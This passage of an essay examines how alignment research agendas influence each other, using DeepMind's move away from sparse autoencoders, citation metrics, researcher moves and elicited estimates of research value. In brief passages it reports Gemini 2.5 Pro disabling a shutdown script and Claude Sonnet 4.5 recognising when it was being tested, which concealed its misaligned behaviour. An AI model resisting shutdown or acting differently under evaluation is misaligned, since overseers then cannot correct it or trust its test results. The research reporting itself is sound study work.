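Smith and colleagues described the probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". But other groups had recently reported poor results for autoencoders in probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The team reasoned that if the technique were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where it beat simpler methods. They gave autoencoder research lower priority, without ruling out a return to it, and turned to comparing models with each other,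 studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering.

At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team recommends that researchers start with a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, then find a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards it. They should try simple methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but only for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task to test what they think they have found.

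Google DeepMind's companion post, *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?*, lists problems that suit this approach, such as rigorously establishing why a model took a harmful action. The team had already tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. They read the model's chain of thought and guessed that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. Once they clarified the prompt, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its internals.

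### Which reasons came from other agendas

The probing experiment is the most visible cause of the change, but Nanda gave it limited weight. In the discussion of the spring post, he said he had not changed his mind "solely" because of it. He also cited several other failed applications, including unlearning, and known defects, such as concepts the autoencoder misses and latents that fail to respond when their concept is present. The few successes on practical tasks seemed contrived to him, or were limited to discovery. The team disagreed about how much the probing result should count.

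All of that concerns interpretability's own methods, and the December post adds more problems of the same kind. Autoencoders still rebuild activations with significant error. When researchers disable one part of a model, other parts can compensate, which makes the experiment hard to interpret.

The example that Nanda put first in his talk came from testing models for misalignment. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. One told the model, in effect, that it was in a test, and the other that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference from the activations while the model ran, and the misalignment rate rose to about 8%. According to Google DeepMind, autoencoders did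 no better than this very simple form of steering. (The intervention could itself have caused some of the misbehaviour, so researchers have to check for side effects.)

This example involves transfers in both directions. Anthropic's testers used steering, a technique from interpretability, and their success gave interpretability researchers a reason to work on similar problems. An adoption count could include the testers' use of steering but not the effect on Nanda's team.

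However, the example probably only reinforced a change that was already under way. Nanda called it "pretty influential", but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, about six months after the team had lowered the priority of autoencoders. *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, a list of the team's posts, also includes a job advertisement for applied interpretability from about a month before the negative results. Before Sonnet 4.5 came out, Nanda had told Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. According to a footnote in the December post, the team's view rests on many projects and does not depend on this one.

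The table sorts the main reasons by where they came from.

| Reason | Origin | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probes generalised worse than linear ones | Interpretability | Whether a linear probe is an interpretability method |
| Defects of autoencoders and failed applications | Interpretability | Whether better autoencoders would fix them |
| New models show richer misbehaviour, such as recognising tests | General AI progress, and the researchers who test models | How much the testers' findings added to what the team saw for itself |
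| Models with planted flaws, and games in which auditors look for them | Auditing | How to divide credit for work that interpretability researchers helped to do |
| Simple steering worked on Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's tests, using a method from interpretability | How far it changed plans that the team already had |
| Earlier arguments for practical work | Several agendas | When they persuaded anyone |

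The first row depends on whether the estimator counts linear probes as interpretability. Marks, the Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the hidden-objectives study, thinks a linear probe is an ordinary machine learning baseline unless researchers use the direction it finds. On his definition, a method from outside interpretability succeeded at the task, and the team should have become more doubtful about the whole field. If probes do belong to interpretability, as the field's researchers often assume, one of its methods outperformed another. Marks also argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not make sparse probes generalise better, so the experiment was a poor test of autoencoders in particular.

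The fourth row has the best direct evidence of an outside influence. In a social media exchange that Marks later copied into the comments, Nanda told him that he was especially interested in debugging tasks, "partially inspired by your auditing game". Nanda was saying that a result from another agenda had affected which questions he wanted to pursue.

Problems with interpretability's own methods are enough to explain why the team put less work into autoencoders, and almost all the reasons in the spring post are of this kind. Those problems don't explain why the team moved to deception and evaluation awareness instead of, say, a different way of decomposing activations. The new models and the work of testers and auditors are more likely explanations for that choice. The team has not published a breakdown, so this is an inference from the order of events and the reasons the team chose to mention.

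### Whether anyone could have seen it coming

One critic replied to the December post that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable". The critic had doubted mechanistic interpretability for years and had therefore left interpretability out of a 2021 survey of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. Many readers disagreed with the comment.

Leaving a topic off a list is a weak prediction because it doesn't specify which methods will fail or when. If the critic was right, they may deserve credit for good judgement, but they may not have had much influence on the decision, since the team kept working on autoencoders through 2024 despite such doubts.

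Foreseeability also affects how much credit the probing experiment deserves. If the other groups' results would have persuaded the team within a month or two, the experiment redirected little work. When several negative results would each have been enough to persuade the team, removing any one of them changes nothing, just as calculus would have been invented without Newton because Leibniz also invented it.

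However, the critic also suggested that the field deferred too much to its leading figures. If that is why researchers ignored earlier warnings, they might have ignored further warnings from outside too. The team's own experiment would then have mattered more, because the team was more likely to believe its own results.

Some of the credit belongs to people whose influence left almost no record. In the December post's acknowledgements, the team thanks Rohin Shah for many conversations over the years and for having been right about many of these points well before they were. The team also thanks several people who had made the arguments publicly, including Buck Shlegeris, who works on keeping AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. That agenda may well have influenced the team, but a line of thanks is not enough to estimate how much.

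### Measuring how far a team moved

An estimator can measure the distance of a move without knowing its cause. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, developed a measure for individual researchers that they call pivot size. They count how often a new paper refers to each journal, do the same for the author's papers from the previous three years, and compare the two lists:

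pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Here a is the list of counts for the earlier papers and b is the list for the new one. The product a · b is the sum, over all journals, of the two counts multiplied together. The length ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in a. Pivot size is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if the two lists have no journals in common. In a supplement to the paper, Hill and colleagues give three examples of researchers whose 2020 papers on COVID-19 had pivot sizes of 0.18, 0.51 and 0.95.

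The main analysis covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents, according to Nature Asia's summary (2025). For patents, it used technology classes instead of journals. On average, papers with larger pivots were harder to publish, received fewer citations and were less likely to be in the most cited 5%. If the same holds in alignment research, citation counts would undervalue even the papers that a team writes after changing direction.

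We can adapt the measure to agendas by replacing journals with agendas and a researcher with a team. The citation counts below are invented, and each row covers all the papers a team published in one year.

| | Reverse engineering | Probing and steering | Tests of model misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 40 | 10 |
| After | 10 | 40 | 80 |

The two rows have a · b = 80 × 10 + 40 × 40 + 10 × 80 = 3,200. Each has a length of √(80² + 40² + 10²) = 90. So

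pivot size = 1 − 3,200/(90 × 90) = 0.60.

That is a substantial move, and the table shows where the team went, but the result doesn't show why. It would still be 0.60 if a failed experiment had driven the team out of reverse engineering, a new model had made misbehaviour more interesting to study, or a manager had reassigned everybody. It would also be the same if the team had made the opposite move, because the formula treats the two rows alike. Hill and colleagues have a similar problem identifying causes in their patent data, where they suggest that some inventors make large pivots because their companies send them into new areas.

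Changes in membership can also move a team's score. Two of the December post's eight authors were not authors on the spring one. One of them, Josh Engels, had worked on the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues that the spring post cites.

The choice of categories affects the score too. If the estimator merges the first two columns into "interpretability", the rows become (120, 10) and (50, 80), and the pivot size falls to 0.40. Hill and colleagues found the same effect when they replaced 40,225 journals with 154 fields. With fields, only 5% of papers had a pivot size above 0.5.

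A matched comparison could remove some of the movement that would have happened anyway. Suppose similar teams that had never used autoencoders moved by 0.45 on average over the same period, because new models drew everyone towards studying misbehaviour. The team in the example moved by 0.15 more, and the failure of autoencoders could plausibly explain the difference. Hill and colleagues use a related design to study how researchers respond to retractions. They matched a list of retracted papers to their database, which gave 13,455 cases, and set up treatment and control groups.

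The design is harder to use for a public negative result because the comparison teams can read it too. If it also affects their plans, the difference of 0.15 understates the result's effect. The comparison teams may also have avoided autoencoders because they were already more interested in practical problems. Even a perfect comparison would measure the combined effect of everything that made autoencoders look worse in 2025, including other groups' results, rather than the effect of the probing experiment alone.

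Pivot size also doesn't account for work that stops. If the team had halved its output and kept the same mix of citations, its counts would have gone from (80, 40, 10) to (40, 20, 5), and its pivot size would be 0.

### What citation and reuse counts would miss

Papers that the team decided not to write can't cite the result that led to that decision. An estimator might notice that the team was publishing less on autoencoders, but slower experiments or a stricter publication policy could cause the same decline.

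A negative result also gives other teams very little to adopt. The procedure for tracking sparse autoencoders misses any team that decides not to use one after reading the spring post, even though the evidence supports that decision. It does count a team that runs an autoencoder as a baseline to check whether the doubts are justified, so the adoption count can rise while confidence in the technique falls.

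The linear probes in the post worked so well that Smith and colleagues suggest developers could use such probes to monitor models cheaply for unsafe behaviour. An adoption count might include this use, but it would measure the spread of linear probes, which were already common, and not the decision to work less on autoencoders.

Ordinary citation counts would do slightly better if they included forum posts. Researchers who change their plans because of the negative results may cite them in a later paper to explain their choice of method. But that citation would count the same as one in a literature review by somebody who changed nothing. Researchers who leave the subject have no reason to cite the results.

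So the usual measures would capture the small, easily copied part of this case and miss most of the rest. This bias should appear outside interpretability too, whenever a result's main effect is to stop work, and it will be largest when the people who stop would have produced a lot.

### The trace that a published strategy leaves

One could reply that this change of direction did leave a trace, since the team's posts are public and other people have responded to them. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists "pragmatic interpretability" as an agenda, with the December post among its outputs. Another post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that judging interpretability against simpler methods favors work that improves a metric over work that produces understanding. An estimator would learn more about this case from such documents than from any citation count.

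That is a good argument for reading strategy documents, but they are still testimony. The December post is partly meant to persuade, since the team wants more interpretability researchers to take the same approach. The team also wrote it months after the main decision, when it could choose examples that fitted the lesson, such as Sonnet 4.5. The spring post is better evidence about the original decision because the team wrote it closer to the time and included results that counted in autoencoders' favour.

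The replies and listings are also poor evidence of how far the change spread. The Shallow Review estimates that pragmatic interpretability has the equivalent of 30–60 full-time researchers. The December post probably didn't recruit many of them, because the review came out only about two weeks later. Most were presumably doing this kind of research already, and the post helped give it a name.

The larger problem is selection bias. The critic who called the outcome foreseeable also said, "Most people pivot quietly." A team needs time to write a long account of abandoned work and enough security to admit its mistakes. A doctoral student who drops a failed project may never tell anyone outside the group, and a company may not want competitors to know what it has stopped doing.

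If the teams that publish differ from the others, their accounts give a misleading picture of why teams change direction. Suppose that ten teams change course because of their own failed experiments, and ten because of results from other agendas. Four of the first ten publish their reasons, since they have data to report, but only one of the others does. Someone who read all five statements would conclude that 80% of changes came from a team's own results, when the true figure is 50%. (These numbers are invented, and the bias could run the other way.)

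Teams would reduce this problem if they recorded each year what they intended to work on. An estimator could then see which projects disappeared and ask about them, without waiting for a public explanation. Companies would probably not publish such lists, but some might show them to an outside evaluator in confidence.

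## Researchers who change teams

Researchers take methods and judgement with them when they change teams, so their moves may reveal influence that citations miss. The best-documented moves in alignment are hard to interpret because the team a researcher joined had usually chosen its direction before they arrived. Better estimates come from other sciences, where researchers have studied arrivals and losses that people in the affected field did not choose.

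### Interpretability researchers

Chris Olah has worked on interpretability at three companies. According to his website, he worked at Google Brain, led interpretability research at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. In June 2026, Fortune described him as Anthropic's interpretability research lead. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI with Olah and now runs Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the field studied vision models until 2020 and found, for example, how a model combines evidence of wheels into a "car detector". Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company and applied it to language models. In 2021 they developed some of the basic mathematics and software for this.

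We can't compare Anthropic's work before and after Olah arrived, because Anthropic didn't exist before then. He also helped choose the direction he then worked on. The switch from images to language might have happened at OpenAI too, since language models were becoming more important everywhere.

Neel Nanda joined DeepMind's existing language model interpretability team after working with Olah at Anthropic and then doing independent research. He was about to start when he recorded an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023). His earlier papers explained mechanisms in small models. One described induction heads, which help a model repeat patterns from earlier in a text. He and his colleagues first understood them in two-layer models, then found them in every transformer they checked, up to about 13 billion parameters.

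Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but took over the team a few months later when its lead unexpectedly stepped down. He probably didn't bring the team's 2025 change of direction with him. MATS's profile *Neel Nanda* dates his growing pessimism about ambitious interpretability to mid-2024, more than a year after he joined. He also drew partly on Anthropic's published tests, which reached his team without anyone changing teams.

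Both men changed companies but kept working on interpretability. Unless the estimator defines agendas much more narrowly, their moves show an agenda spreading to new employers rather than a transfer between agendas.

### From OpenAI's Superalignment team to Anthropic

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, in July 2023. The plan, which Leike discussed in episode 24 of AXRP (2023), was to build a trustworthy AI system that could do alignment research at a human level, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years. Leike resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. According to a press report from that May, cited in Wikipedia's *Jan Leike*, OpenAI's safety teams had lost at least seven researchers in the preceding months.

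His new team's topics look very similar to his earlier work. Leike writes on his page that the team studies how to align an automated alignment researcher, and works on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and robustness to jailbreaks. Weak-to-strong generalization is about whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor's labels and outperform the supervisor. He had co-written a paper on it at OpenAI.

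Anthropic was already working on scalable oversight and had developed Constitutional AI before Leike joined. When he was hired, the news site Data Phoenix relayed a report that Anthropic's existing scalable oversight researchers would move under him. He is more likely to have brought weak-to-strong generalization and the automated researcher, though Anthropic could also have taken up the former from the OpenAI paper.

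It is harder to say which later work belongs on the list. Anthropic's auditing agents arguably count as automated alignment research, but that label is broad, and Anthropic had its own reasons to automate audits.

Author lists give only weak evidence of moves in 2025 and 2026. Jeff Wu co-wrote OpenAI's papers on weak-to-strong generalization and on training models with human feedback. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) lists him at Anthropic. This looks like a move from one agenda to another, but an author list doesn't show when he changed employer or whether he had already worked on interpretability at OpenAI.

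### Comparing a team with one that hired nobody

To estimate a move's effect, we can compare the change in the receiving team's topics with the change in a similar team that hired nobody from the source agenda. Let T be the share of the receiving team's papers that address the source agenda's topics, and C the same share for the comparison team. The difference-in-differences estimate is

effect = (T_after − T_before) − (C_after − C_before).

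In this invented example, an auditing team hires two interpretability researchers, and each period lasts two years.

| Team | Papers on model internals, before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired two interpretability researchers | 4 of 40 (10%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | +25 points |
| Hired nobody from interpretability | 6 of 40 (15%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | +10 points |

The effect is 25 − 10 = 15 percentage points, or six papers in 40. Both teams could read the same interpretability papers, so the estimate covers only what the two people added beyond their agenda's publications.

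The calculation assumes that the first team would also have gained 10 points without the hires. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. An analyst can check whether the two teams' shares moved together in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to do so without the hires.

The estimate also includes the newcomers' own papers. Suppose they wrote or co-wrote five of the 14. Of the other 35 papers the team published after hiring them, nine (26%) are about model internals, so the estimate falls to about 6 points. The larger figure measures how the team's output changed, and the smaller one measures how far the change spread to colleagues who weren't writing with the newcomers. Both are worth reporting because writing a paper together is one of the main ways colleagues learn from each other.

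Chance is a bigger problem, because even if all the papers were independent, the standard error of the 15-point estimate would be about 13 points. With two teams of this size, we can't distinguish a fairly large effect from no effect.

Publication dates can also distort the result. The weak-to-strong paper appeared at a conference in July 2024, two months after Leike left OpenAI, so a count by conference date would credit OpenAI with work on the topic after his departure. Project start dates would be better, but outsiders seldom know them.

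### When the team has already chosen its direction

The main threat to such an estimate is that teams hire people for work they have already decided to do. Suppose the auditing team in the example had decided to study model internals before it advertised the two jobs. If the two people it hired had declined, it would have hired two others and reached 30% instead of 35%. Hiring these particular people therefore added 5 percentage points, but the formula still gives 15.

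Even if trends matched in earlier years, the team might have chosen its new direction before the hires, perhaps by only a month. Job advertisements, internal plans and half-finished projects would be more informative. A better comparison would be a team that made the same researchers an offer and was turned down, since it presumably wanted to go in the same direction. However, companies have little reason to disclose their rejected offers.

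The alignment cases all have this problem to some degree. Anthropic's founders chose interpretability together, DeepMind already had a team for Nanda to join, and Anthropic already had scalable oversight researchers for Leike to lead. Nanda's promotion is slightly better evidence than his hiring because the vacancy was unexpected, though DeepMind still chose who filled it.

### Chemists forced out of Germany

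Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013), in *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, studied moves caused by persecution. In April 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors, and extended the dismissals to Austria in 1938. Of 535 academic chemists in the two countries, 93 lost their posts and 26 later worked in the United States.

The researchers used 166 patent classes in which academic chemists from Germany or Austria held US patents. Émigrés had patented in 60 of them, and the other 106 served as the comparison. The outcome was the number of patents by US inventors, excluding the émigrés' own.

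| Patent classes | US inventors' patents per class per year, before 1933 | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| With patents only by other German chemists | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

Subtracting one change from the other gives 107.8 extra patents per class per year. After adjusting for factors such as the age of each class and patenting by foreigners, Moser and colleagues estimated 75.4, a 31% increase.

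The émigrés might still have picked fields that were about to grow in America. So the researchers looked instead at classes in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, whether or not those chemists ever reached the United States. Nobody could have chosen these fields with American prospects after 1933 in mind. US inventors' patents rose by 57.8 a year more in these classes than in the others. The classes were also about 34 percentage points more likely to be ones with émigré patents. If the émigrés account for the whole of the extra rise, their effect is

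57.8 / 0.339 ≈ 170 patents per class per year,

or 71%. The higher figure fits historical accounts in which anti-Semitism kept émigrés out of the most promising American fields. The result is not completely secure, though. Once the researchers allowed each class its own earlier trend, many of the yearly estimates were no longer statistically significant.

Two of the findings would affect how we measure moves in alignment. Most of the increase came from inventors who were new to the émigrés' fields, while inventors already there did not become more productive. An estimator who followed only a team's existing members would miss this kind of effect. Leike used the announcement of his move to say that he was hiring. The effect was also slow, peaking in the 1950s and early 1960s, so a two-year window would have missed most of it.

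Newcomers can also crowd out existing researchers. Moser and colleagues cite a study by Borjas and Doran of Soviet mathematicians who emigrated to the United States. American mathematicians already working in the same fields published less afterwards, possibly because they had to compete for journal space and other resources. Newcomers to a safety team could have a similar effect, because places on the team and computing time are also limited.

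### The team left behind

A move can also weaken the old team. Moser and colleagues note that Waldinger, in separate work, found large and lasting declines in research output at German departments that dismissed scientists. He attributed the declines to the lower quality of later hires rather than to the loss of the dismissed scientists' help. If the same holds for alignment teams, the harm from losing a leader could take years to appear, as good candidates go elsewhere.

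Losing a leader can also open a subfield to other researchers. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2015) examined biomedical subfields after the deaths of 452 eminent scientists who were still active. The dead scientists' collaborators published far fewer articles in these subfields, while everyone else published 8.6% more on average.

Azoulay and colleagues chose the 452 scientists from a list of 12,935 elite life scientists. They built each subfield from papers with similar words and subject keywords, without using citations or co-authorship, and compared it with subfields of similar scientists who had not died. The new articles came mostly from researchers in other fields, not from the dead scientist's established rivals. These articles drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited. The researchers found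 little sign that the stars had used their power over funding or journals to keep outsiders away. Instead, outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge them. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star had left behind a close-knit group of collaborators.

This is evidence of a change of direction caused by somebody's absence, which is unusual. But a researcher who moves to a competitor is still in the field. Leike went on working on much the same problems at Anthropic, so anyone who had been reluctant to disagree with him still had as much reason to hold back. His departure mainly created an opening inside OpenAI, for whoever set the direction there next.

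The loss can also inflate the difference-in-differences estimate. In a small field, the team most similar to the receiving one may be the team that the researchers left. If that team is the comparison, and its share of papers on model internals falls from 15% to 5% because they have gone, the estimate becomes 25 − (−10) = 35 points, which counts the old team's loss as part of the new team's gain. For the field as a whole, the loss should be subtracted from the gain. If one team gains six papers on a topic and the other loses five, the move has added one paper.

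### Few moves and few teams

Moser and colleagues had only 26 émigrés, but they observed 166 patent classes over 51 years, for a total of more than 8,000 yearly observations. Alignment has a handful of large teams, most with a few years of data. A single new model can also change every team's topics at once.

The 2024 departures from OpenAI resemble the dismissals in that Leike left over a dispute about safety at OpenAI, which Anthropic's research plans did not cause. An estimator could therefore use the design of the study of chemists. They would list the topics that all departing researchers, including those who left the field, had worked on before the dispute. They would also list the topics of colleagues who stayed. If the leavers' topics then grew faster at other teams than the stayers' topics did, the departures might be the reason.

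With perhaps a dozen topics, this design could suggest the direction of an effect but would show little about its size. Some of the topics would have grown anyway. Weak-to-strong generalization, for instance, had just been the subject of an OpenAI paper. The researchers also chose their new teams, and the design can only partly correct for that.

These percentages should not be applied to alignment research. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results where collaboration is organised differently. Most biomedical researchers work in small, fairly independent subfields, and large alignment teams that share an employer's models and computers are organised quite differently. The 31% increase in patents is no better a guide to what happens when two people join an auditing team.

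### Knowledge that papers leave out

Moves between teams are worth tracking because some knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't fully write it down. An experienced interpretability researcher may sense that a clean-looking result comes from a bug. Research taste, the judgement of which problems are worth the time, is also hard to write down. A paper reports the project its researchers chose and usually leaves out the ones they rejected, but a new colleague can explain in a meeting why another proposed project would fail too.

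The émigré study has some evidence for this kind of learning. Americans who had patented jointly with an émigré became especially active in émigré fields after 1940 and remained so through the 1950s. Moser and colleagues interpret the delay as the time it took professors to pass on what they knew. People who had patented with those co-inventors, but not with an émigré, also became more active. The pattern is consistent with tacit knowledge passing from person to person, though energetic inventors may have found each other.

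In alignment, someone estimating this influence could check whether a newcomer's close colleagues changed topics more than others on the same team did. The effect of the newcomer's research taste would be harder to detect, since it may mainly lead the team to abandon weak projects sooner. Interviews about dropped projects would help more than a list of papers.

A record of moves also misses contact between people who stay where they are. Leike worked at DeepMind when he co-wrote a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with Paul Christiano and Amodei, who were then at OpenAI. Dating the exchange between the two companies from Leike's later move to OpenAI would put it years too late. Visits and conversations usually leave even less of a record than a joint paper, and the researchers with several affiliations in the 200-paper network are only the contacts who published.

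Shared mentors are a particular problem for the comparison team. Nanda has mentored about 50 people, and Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours thought that seven were doing important work at frontier AI companies. A team that hired nobody directly from an interpretability group may still employ someone who learned interpretability from Nanda. If such a person accounts for 4 of the comparison team's 10 points in the invented example, an unaffected team would have gained only 6, and the estimate for the two hires should be 19 points instead of 15.

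## Researchers asked to put numbers on the value of research

Conversations and dropped projects leave few records, so someone estimating an outside influence may have to ask the people involved how much it mattered. Two small experiments from 2022 suggest that researchers can rank pieces of research by value fairly consistently, but can't reliably say how many times more valuable one is than another. Neither experiment covered transfers between agendas, but the problems they ran into are a good guide to choosing questions for a questionnaire on transfers.

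### Fifteen documents compared in pairs

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, asked six researchers to compare 15 documents, which ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Each participant spent an hour or two on the task. The answers became a scale as follows:

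1. An app shows two documents, and the participant enters how many times as valuable the first is as the second.
2. The app chooses the pairs by merge sort, a procedure that builds short ordered lists and merges them into longer ones. A standard merge sort of 15 items needs at most 45 of the 105 possible comparisons. It also stops anyone from ranking A above B, B above C and C above A.
3. One document, a paper on Goodhart's law, serves as the reference and has a value of 1.
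4. For any other document, find every chain of comparisons that runs steadily up or steadily down to the reference. Multiply the ratios along each chain, then take the geometric mean of the results.

For example, if three chains imply that a document is worth 60, 20 and 25 times the reference, its value is (60 × 20 × 25)^(1/3), or about 31.

The six participants ranked the documents in similar orders but disagreed greatly about how much more valuable one was than another. On average, a participant's highest rating was 7.6 orders of magnitude above their lowest, a factor of about 40 million. Fin Moorhouse's ratings spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude and Gavin Leech's spanned 12.6.

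A wide range may be correct. One commenter on *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* defended a gap of 11 orders of magnitude between a wiki stub and the book *Superintelligence*, arguing that the stub had 100,000 times fewer readers, concerned an issue 1,000 times less important and made 1,000 times fewer new points. But Moorhouse's and Leech's ranges differ by a factor of more than 30 million, so at most one of them can be roughly right.

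Individual participants also gave inconsistent answers. If A is x times as valuable as B, and B is y times as valuable as C, then A should be xy times as valuable as C. Misha Yagudin's answers along one chain were 2, 100 and 2, which implies that the top document was worth 400 times the bottom one, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33. Leech took particular care to be consistent, yet two sets of his comparisons implied ratios of 10 and 50,000 for the same pair of documents.

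We can measure this kind of inconsistency in orders of magnitude:

inconsistency = |log₁₀(ratio by one route ÷ ratio by another)|.

Yagudin's two estimates, 400 and 33, differ by 1.1 orders of magnitude, and Leech's two differ by 3.7. Averaging hides this inconsistency, because the geometric mean of 400 and 33 is 115, which looks plausible by itself. Anyone who publishes such an average should publish the inconsistency too.

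Sempere had hoped to turn the group's average into a shared unit of research value, but the results made him more sceptical of that idea. He also found that some participants weren't sure what "value" meant. That could account for some of the disagreement, since counterfactual values and Shapley shares can differ widely. A commenter had very little intuition for counterfactual impact without thinking deeply about each case, because it depends on consequences such as whether a report changed a funder's decision.

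### Nine grants valued in two ways

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) specified which kind of value to estimate. The six participants had to estimate each grant's counterfactual value relative to the others, judged after the fact. He ruled out Shapley values because estimating them "is a headache". The nine grants came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder. At least four of the participants had also taken part in the first experiment.

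They began with two methods. One used the same app, but with ranges, so "1 to 10" meant 90% confidence that the ratio lay between those numbers. The other used a tree of comparisons, in which participants compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compared the reference grants with one year of Paul Christiano's work.

Five participants each used both methods on nine grants, and each method gave a 90% interval for every grant. Sempere was very surprised that the same person's two intervals often did not overlap. This happened in 19 of the 45 pairs, with six from one participant and only one from another.

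That is too many for well-calibrated estimates. A well-calibrated 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten. Two intervals that both contain the true value must overlap, so a pair can fail to overlap only if at least one interval misses it. That should happen in at most 20% of pairs, or nine out of 45. The 45 pairs aren't independent, because one bad comparison can shift the estimates for several grants at once, but the intervals were probably too narrow. Sempere thought so too, and suggested that some participants may have estimated expected values instead of the full range of possible values.

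Participants then saw their two sets of estimates side by side and made a best guess. About a month after the initial estimates, they discussed the grants for an hour and made new estimates by dividing roughly 100 points among the grants. This time the participants' ranges mostly overlapped. For a grant to Oxford University for research on the global politics of AI, one participant's range was 0.1 to 1000, another's was 48 to 90 and a third's was −16 to 54. The other three ranges lay between 20 and 233.

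Overlap is a lenient test of agreement. The first of those ranges would overlap with almost any other range. The second and third also overlap, but only from 48 to 54. Yet one of those participants thought the grant was worth about half of the total or more, and the other thought it might have done harm.

### Accuracy or deference

Sempere suggests that participants may have agreed because they learned the same facts from each other or because they gave in to social pressure. Deference could even improve the estimates if the group correctly identified who knew most about each grant. He considers convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy, and suggests comparing the group's estimates with those of people who had not joined the discussion.

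"Weak" seems right. The answers that failed to overlap came from the same person using two methods, while the later agreement was between different people using a third, so comparing them doesn't show what the discussion achieved. One participant attributed the convergence to common sense and to people moving points between grants. Another doubted everyone's numbers, including their own, because hardly any of the participants had made such estimates before.

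They had also all received a briefing that contained some of Sempere's opinions. He wasn't very worried, since anchoring on an accurate opinion does little harm. A reader of the draft replied that this wasn't reassuring, because Sempere would naturally think his own opinions accurate.

After the first experiment, a commenter had proposed discussing the largest disagreements and then repeating the ratings. People often disagree because one of them lacks a fact, such as how many buyers of a book read it. The commenter warned that the method works less well when some participants are more persuasive or have higher status than others, and suggested using the change in someone's ratings to measure how fragile the original ones were. Asking everyone who changed a rating to write down why would also help show who had learned a new fact and who had only deferred to a colleague.

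For important decisions, Sempere recommends estimating each step by which a project has its effect. His example is GovAI, an Oxford group. He assumes a 12% chance that someone builds human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind is then the one to build it. He also assumes that GovAI raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. The product is 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.16%. Sempere gives 0.081%, apparently because he also multiplied by the initial 50%. Readers can find this error because he wrote down every step, but they can't check Yagudin's 33 in the same way.

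### Authors who prefer their own papers

The people who know most about how one agenda's results changed another usually worked on one of the two. *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications* (Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen, 2016) studied how authors judge their own work against other people's. The team emailed 19,546 researchers at three American universities, and 1,819 took part. Each participant saw up to ten pairs of papers and answered the question "Which paper do you believe is more influential for your own research?" The survey showed each paper's title, authors, journal and year, but not its citation count.

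The papers came from each respondent's own publications and from the ten most cited papers the respondent had referenced. At one university, random papers also served as a control.

| Pair | Choice | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Own paper and a top-cited paper | Own paper | 61% |
| Two own papers | The more cited one | 61% |
| Two top-cited papers | The more cited one | 51% |
| Own paper and a random paper | Own paper | 97% |

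In the first row, the respondent's own paper had more citations in only 0.5% of pairs. Radicchi and colleagues call the preference a bias, but they also give an innocent explanation. The question was about influence on the respondents' own research, and researchers base much of their work on their own earlier results. Researchers also know their own papers best.

Either explanation creates a problem for someone estimating a transfer. If we ask auditing researchers how much an interpretability result changed their work, they will probably give a lot of credit to their own earlier projects, and so may give too little to the result. The interpretability researchers may give it too much, although Radicchi and colleagues did not ask anyone how much their own papers had influenced other people. If both sides favour themselves, the true size of the transfer lies between their answers.

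Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) surveyed 138 people who work on natural language processing for *From Insights to Actions*; 61% of them did not work on interpretability. Most agreed that progress over the previous five years would have been slower, but not impossible, without interpretability and analysis research. The respondents who did such research rated its effect lower than the others did. They may have been thinking of the average paper in their field, while outsiders may have read only the best ones. People can apparently overrate their own papers and still judge their own field harshly, so an estimator shouldn't apply a standard discount to answers from the source agenda's researchers.

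When two answers differ, it is better to report both and find out why. Comparisons within one person's work seem more reliable. In the second row of the table, the preference for the more cited paper rose to almost 75% when the two papers were at least 50 citations apart. Similarly, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that when authors ranked their own submissions, the ones they ranked high gained citations about twice as fast as the ones they ranked low. So a source researcher might be asked which of their five results affected auditors most, rather than whether their work mattered more than somebody else's.

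### What surveys of the field have asked

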